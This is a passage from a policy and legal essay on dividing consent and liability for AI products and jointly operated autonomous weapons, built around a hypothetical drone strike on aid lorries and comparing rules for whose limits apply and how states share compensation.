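In a 2025 paper, Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari use a mathematical model in which a developer builds a general AI model and chooses how much to invest in its safety. A specialist then adapts it for a particular market, and the two share the revenue. They find that a weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard at all, because the developer can expect the specialist to do the work needed to meet the standard and so does less itself. Stronger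 rules in the right places can leave both firms better off. The result is theoretical, and real developers also worry about their reputation, as OpenAI's quick suspension of FoloToy suggests. But it is a reason to be cautious about contracts that make the app maker bear the whole cost of an accident.

European lawmakers had planned a second directive, on AI liability, that would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, including for kinds of harm that product liability doesn't cover, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new proposal in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centrist groups in the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back. For now, someone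 who loses savings or a job because of an AI system must usually rely on a contract or ordinary national law, and may first have to find out which firm in the chain made the mistake.

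## Proposed rules for dividing consent and liability

States that operate a weapon together have not agreed whose limits apply to it. They also have no rule like the one that will soon let someone injured by a defective AI product in the European Union claim the whole loss from any liable firm. Lawyers and defence analysts have proposed answers to both problems, which can be compared using one case involving Arland, Borland and Corland.

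Arland flies a surveillance aircraft whose model marks military vehicles. Arland's orders require an officer to approve each attack. Borland's armed drones may attack without approval inside an agreed area. A commander from Corland configured the network between them to send any mark made with at least 80 per cent confidence straight to the nearest drone. One evening the model marks six lorries with 83 per cent confidence, and a Borland drone destroys them. They were carrying medicine for an aid agency. The drivers' families and the agency have lost 9 million. This example assumes that the attack broke the duty to take feasible precautions, which binds all three states, because otherwise none of them would owe anything.

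In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) describes the same three candidates for responsibility: the state whose weapon struck, the state whose sensors cued it, and the commander who set the network's threshold. He points out that nobody designates one of them in advance. The case may soon become real. NATO wants its members to deploy "systems of systems" together and to manage different levels of autonomy within them. In *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) mention a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented case of its kind in that war.

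### The strictest limit governs

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, proposes that each state sharing a system declare its threshold for permitting an attack in a form that software can read. The system would apply the most restrictive threshold by default and log which one it had applied. The allies would also rehearse their disagreements in exercises.

Under this rule, Borland's drone would have had to wait for an officer. The officer might have noticed the aid agency's markings or trusted the label, as the Patriot crew did in 2003.

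Oktenli had set out a fuller design a month earlier, in Geopolitical Monitor's *A Question no Data Standard can Answer*. Each state's declaration would list the levels of autonomy it accepts, such as intercepting incoming missiles, attacking under supervision, or starting an attack within agreed rules. Software would then cap the system at the most conservative level that every member can endorse. It would recalculate that cap whenever a state joined, left or changed its declaration, or when a patrol turned into a war. If a partner dropped out of contact, the system's authority would shrink and recover only after fresh authorisation.

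Individual strikes would also need cryptographic signatures from the member states. One signature could be enough to intercept a confirmed incoming threat. An attack on a type of target the partners had vetted could need signatures from a majority of states. Any other attack could need signatures from every state, which would give each one a veto over those attacks.

The majority rule protects Arland less than it first appears to, because Borland and Corland could sign for the attack on the lorries without Arland. The cap would still require a person to approve the attack, but that person need not be from Arland. In Oktenli's example of a four-nation naval patrol, a vetted target needs only two of the four signatures, which is less than a majority.

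It can also be hard to say which limit is the strictest. Suppose Arland requires approval but accepts up to five expected civilian deaths, while Borland needs no approval but accepts no expected deaths. Taking the stricter rule on each point produces a system that needs approval and accepts no expected deaths, which is more restrictive than either state's own policy. Someone must also decide when two differently worded policies mean the same thing. The Cove, an Australian Army website, counts three formulations among Australia's coalition partners. Deciding which are equivalent is largely a political question, although Oktenli calls the whole matter "an engineering problem with an engineering solution". CSET's *Coalition Operations*, a study of AI that helps allied commanders decide, found that the main obstacles to adopting such AI were political or bureaucratic.

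Critics of a strictest-limit rule usually complain that it rewards hold-outs. A state that brings one sensor could slow down every drone in the coalition, or declare an extreme limit to win a concession on something else. Oktenli's design addresses this problem fairly well because it allows different caps for different parts of a force. If Arland supplies 30 of every 100 targets, the coalition could wait for approval on those 30 and attack the other 70 under Borland's rules. Arland's power to obstruct would then be roughly proportional to its contribution.

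Publishing the limits carries a separate risk. *Allied Autonomy Is Creating a New Seam in Extended Deterrence* (Global Security Review, 2026), also by Oktenli, warns that visibly different national rules show an adversary where an alliance will hesitate, but it also recommends that allies publish their rules. A register open only to the partners would be safer, though an enemy could still learn a good deal by provoking the drones and watching how they respond.

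### Each limit binds only its owner's assets

NATO's national caveats already work this way. Arland's rule covers only Arland's weapons. It doesn't apply to Arland's sensor, so the drone attacks the lorries.

This arrangement fits the law because, as Goddard notes, the same conduct may be lawful for one state and unlawful for another. But it has military drawbacks. Saideman and Auerswald conclude in *Comparing Caveats* that caveats in Afghanistan made the alliance less effective and caused resentment. The more serious objection in a shared system is that Arland can keep its own forces within its rule while its data guides attacks that the rule forbids.

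Arland could respond by attaching its limit to its data. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering sensor data with a licence that records who may receive it and on what export conditions. Contracts between the national systems would govern the exchange. Arland could go further and license its data only for attacks that an officer approves. Borland's software would then have to reject the lorries as a target or ask for approval, as the strictest-limit rule would have required for that attack.

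A licence works only if the software that checks it is reliable, and much of that software belongs to the partners. Corland's network might also merge Arland's images with Borland's radar data into a single track. Unless the network kept a record of every source, nobody could later tell whether the licence applied.

### The lead partner decides

Oktenli rejects the idea that a coalition's commander can settle the matter, because attacks at machine speed leave no time for a commander to decide. That is true of each attack, but Corland's commander did make a decision when he set the threshold at 80 per cent and let the drones attack without asking anyone. Formally assigning that decision to the lead partner would at least make it clear whose decision it was.

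The other partners would have no say beyond choosing whether to join on the lead's terms, and leaving becomes harder once a state has built its forces around the lead's software. The lead would often be the United States, as The National Interest's *Shared Responsibility* predicts. Cole and Wilkinson describe anxiety in Westminster about an American "kill switch", and some British policymakers worry about relying more heavily on an ally they do not trust. Partners would still bear responsibility, as the Netherlands found in the Jaloud case.

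Supporters can reply that a single decision-maker gives the partners someone to question, and that partners can negotiate conditions before they join. For the arrangement to be fair, the lead would also have to accept liability for its decisions. Partners should get that commitment in writing, because at Hawija the United States chose the target and left the Dutch to deal with the survivors.

### Taking part without the forbidden act

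The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, had to address this problem for a whole class of weapon. Cluster munitions scatter small bombs, some of which lie unexploded for years. Many of the states that gave them up are allies of the United States, which did not. Article 1 forbids parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer the weapons, and also to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone else to do so. On its own, the ban on assistance might have made it unlawful for a British officer to serve in an American headquarters that was planning a cluster attack.

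Article 21 was the compromise. Its second paragraph requires each party to tell allies outside the convention about its obligations and to make its best efforts to discourage them from using cluster munitions. The third allows parties, "notwithstanding the provisions of Article 1", to join military operations with states that "might engage in activities prohibited to a State Party". Under the fourth, a party still may not acquire cluster munitions, itself stockpile, transfer or use them, or "expressly request" their use when the choice of munition is within its exclusive control.

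States disagree about whether the third paragraph suspends the ban on assistance. Human Rights Watch and many parties say it does not, so a soldier may serve alongside American forces but may not help with a cluster attack. They argue that it would make no sense for a state to discourage an attack while assisting it. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan have held that the paragraph can override the ban. The wording slightly favours their reading, because "notwithstanding" applies to the whole of Article 1 and the list in the fourth paragraph does not mention assistance. However, their reading fits the treaty's purpose less well.

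Australia wrote the permissive reading into its criminal code in 2012. An Australian commits no offence by an act done during military cooperation with a country outside the convention, unless the act is connected with Australia's own use, acquisition, stockpiling or transfer of the weapons, or is an express request of the kind Article 21 forbids. Britain's 2010 act gives people a defence if they acted in the course of an international military operation. New Zealand's wording is narrower, and its soldiers commit no offence "merely by engaging" in operations with the forces of a country outside the convention. Helping to aim a cluster weapon might therefore be lawful for an Australian soldier and a crime for a New Zealander.

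Suppose Arland had signed a treaty against attacks without human approval, with an exception copied from Article 21. Arland made no express request through its sensor and had no exclusive control over how the drone attacked, so under the Australian approach it would have done nothing wrong. In a kill chain spread over three states, hardly any choice is within one state's exclusive control, so the prohibition would cover almost nothing. The ordinary law on aid or assistance would not make Arland responsible either, because it applies only if the act is unlawful for the state that commits it. Borland has not signed the treaty and breaks no rule simply by attacking without approval.

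The best defence of Article 21 is that American allies might not have joined the convention without it. Those that joined gave up their own cluster munitions, and by the end of 2023 the parties had destroyed the stockpiles they had declared. Under a similar treaty on autonomous weapons, Arland would at least own no drones that attack without approval. If the treaty's drafters wanted to restrict what Arland may contribute to other states' attacks, New Zealand's wording would be a better starting point than Australia's.

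| Rule | Did an officer have to approve the attack on the lorries? | What Arland can do to enforce its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest limit governs | Yes | Declare the limit in advance |
| Each limit binds its owner's assets | No, unless Arland's data carries a condition | License the data or withhold it |
| The lead decides | Only if Corland's commander required it | Negotiate before joining, or leave |
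| Article 21 | No | Discourage Borland and, on the narrow reading, stop sending targets |

### Four ways to divide the bill

Even a good rule on consent will not prevent every unlawful attack, so the partners also need a rule for who compensates the drivers' families. The simplest rule would make the operator, here Borland, pay. The partners could instead share the cost equally, as under NATO's claims formula when all the states involved are responsible. Or an arbitrator could divide the cost according to how much each state controlled or knew.

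Dividing liability by control can give a very different result from dividing it by knowledge. Borland could have had someone look at the drone's video, Corland chose the threshold, and Arland only supplied the mark. An arbitrator who went by control might charge Borland 5 million, Corland 3 million and Arland 1 million. But suppose Arland's tests had shown that its model often mistakes this type of lorry for a military one. Borland had seen one such mistake, and nobody had told Corland's commander. An arbitrator who went by knowledge might charge Arland 5 million, Borland 3 million and Corland 1 million.

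| Amounts in millions | Arland | Borland | Corland | Victims receive if Corland refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator pays | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Shares by control | 1 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| Shares by knowledge | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| Joint and several, with recourse by control | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |

In the last row, the victims can collect everything from Borland, which ends up paying 8 million if Corland refuses.

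Each rule also affects what the partners tell one another. If the operator pays, Borland has a strong reason to ask how often Arland's model is wrong. Arland can answer frankly because it will owe nothing, but for the same reason it has no financial incentive to find out. If the partners split liability equally, their shares are quick to calculate, but a partner gains from disclosing evidence only if the evidence shows that it was not responsible at all.

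Dividing liability by control encourages each state to produce records showing that somebody else made the decisive choice, which investigators would welcome. The states might also understate their control on paper, for instance by calling Corland's threshold a recommendation.

Payment by knowledge discourages testing more than the other rules do. Arland owes 5 million because it tested its model carefully and kept the results. If it had never run the tests, it might have owed much less. An arbitrator can reduce this problem by also counting what a state should have known.

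Under joint and several liability, each partner may have to pay for the others' mistakes, so it has a reason to learn about them beforehand. The law of the sea lets partners avoid this liability by disclosing who is responsible. A state may ask the European Union and its members which of them is responsible for a particular matter. If they do not answer within a reasonable time, or contradict each other, they become jointly and severally liable. Coalitions could adopt the same rule. Under it, NATO's silence about whose aircraft had killed civilians in Libya would have made every participant liable if the strike was unlawful, though the victims' families would still have needed a court willing to hear them.

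### What the Guiding Principles would do

*Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most developed scheme of joint liability for states. Boutin, whose work on military AI appeared earlier, was one of its six authors. The Principles are an often generous interpretation of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, not a treaty. They cover cases in which several states or organisations contribute to a single injury that cannot be divided between them.

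Borland's attack is its own act, but Arland would share responsibility under Principle 6, on aid or assistance, if it "knew or should have known" the circumstances of the wrongful act. The victims would not have to prove that Arland intended to help with anything unlawful. Nollkaemper and colleagues, who list information used for targeting among their examples of assistance, argue that intent can be impossible to prove when states act in secret. A court might not accept this rule, however, because it is close to the Dutch proposal that the International Law Commission did not adopt in 2001.

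Principle 7 would probably cover all three states. It applies when states knowingly take part in a course of conduct to achieve agreed goals and one of them commits a wrongful act while doing so. The goals themselves can be lawful. Unlike the rule on assistance, it sets no minimum contribution, so Arland could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its sensor played only a small part. One example in the commentary is the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, which the United States, Britain, France and Canada carried out before NATO took command.

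Each responsible state then owes the full 9 million under Principle 10, unless its contribution to the injury was negligible, as minor logistical support for a major operation might be. Arland's mark was not negligible, because the drone would not have attacked without it.

A state that has paid in full may recover from the others under Principle 12. Their shares depend on factors such as fault, foreseeability and how remote the damage was. The commentary cites the 1972 convention on damage caused by space objects, which divides the cost according to fault, or equally if nobody can establish the extent of each state's fault.

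That fallback would give Borland a reason to lose its records. Suppose the arbitrator would assign fault in proportion to control if the records showed what happened. If they did not, Borland's share would fall from 5 million to 3 million, and Arland's would rise from 1 million to 3 million. An agreement could prevent this by denying equal shares to any state that cannot produce its own logs.

Oktenli's design would help detect missing logs. Each state would keep its records secret but give its partners a digital fingerprint of the relevant entries at the time of each event. An agreed body could later check that the entries still existed and that nobody had changed them. The fingerprint would not reveal the entries' contents, so the partners would also have to agree who may read the entries after an accident.

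States that paid for harm from a joint operation have sometimes recovered part of the money from their partners without a court order. Australia settled a claim by Nauru over land ruined by phosphate mining while Australia, Britain and New Zealand jointly administered the island. Britain and New Zealand then contributed to the settlement, though Australia had never formally accepted legal responsibility. Rather than rely on such goodwill, a state that expects to pay first should agree with its partners on shares and an arbitrator before the operation.

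The Principles do less for the drivers' families. They recognise that individuals can invoke obligations owed to them, but they do not create a court or remove state immunity. Writing from the perspective of third-world approaches to international law, Chimni traces these limitations to the drafters' decision not to challenge the 2001 articles (*The Articles on State Responsibility and the Guiding Principles of Shared Responsibility*). Joint liability still helps, because the families can bring their claim against whichever of the three states has courts that will hear them. But the state with the most accessible courts will pay most often, and may then prefer not to lend its sensors.

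### Putting the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do that is to make the party that can avoid an accident most cheaply pay for it.

Suppose the coalition can expect one attack like this each year unless somebody changes the system. Arland could spend 4 million a year to improve its model. Borland could spend 2 million to have staff check the drones' video. Corland could spend 300,000 to raise the threshold and send doubtful marks to an officer. Corland is the cheapest avoider, and if it had to pay the 9 million, it would presumably raise the threshold.

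If Borland had to pay instead, it might spend 2 million on checking video, but it would do better to offer Corland, say, 500,000 to change the threshold. When it is unclear who can avoid an accident most cheaply, Calabresi suggested making the party best able to strike such a bargain pay. In a coalition, that party is often the lead, which already deals with all the other members.

But Corland's commander did not know how unreliable the model was with this type of lorry. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed asking which party was best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. Here Arland had the test results, but Corland controlled the threshold.

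An agreement could make liability depend on disclosure. Arland would bear any loss until it gave Corland the model's error rates for the relevant kinds of vehicle, and Corland would bear any loss after that. Arland would then have a reason to test its model and share the results, since it could not disclose rates it had never measured. The *Boyle* defence already gives American military contractors a similar reason to disclose what they know.

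Calabresi's approach has limits in war. It assumes that whoever pays will change its behaviour to save money, but 9 million is little compared with the cost of a military campaign. It also disregards blame. If Borland had ignored repeated warnings, most people would want it to pay something even if Corland could have prevented the attack more cheaply. And the drivers' families should not have to wait while three governments argue about the cost of changing a threshold. The approach is therefore more useful for dividing the cost between partners than for deciding whom the victims may sue.

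### Whether an objection should reduce the bill

Suppose Arland had written to its partners before the operation, objecting to unapproved attacks, but had kept sending them targets. The letter would help Arland, since Borland and Corland went ahead after a clear warning. But it would also show that Arland foresaw the danger and contributed anyway. The Guiding Principles count both fault and foreseeability when states divide the cost, but do not specify which matters more.

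A letter of objection should not by itself reduce a government's share of liability. If it did, governments would send one at the start of each operation and change nothing else. Arland's share should depend on what it did with its sensor. If it objected but kept sending targets without conditions, it should still owe its 1 million. If it licensed its data only for approved attacks and Corland's network removed that condition, Arland should owe nothing and Corland 4 million. In that case Arland might not be responsible at all, unless it should have known that the network was not applying the condition.

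Sometimes a partner cannot stop contributing without endangering others. If Arland's aircraft also warned allied troops of incoming missiles, switching off the sensor could get them killed. A state in that position deserves some credit for objecting if it asked its partners to separate the two uses and they refused. A partner that failed to object because others had withheld the intelligence, as at Hawija, should also pay less, and those who withheld it should pay more.

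None of this should reduce what the victims can claim, even from Arland. Principle 9 would also require each responsible state to try to make the others stop a continuing violation, and according to the commentary, states with more influence should do more. Because Arland supplies targets that the coalition needs, it would have to do more than write another letter if the unlawful attacks continued.
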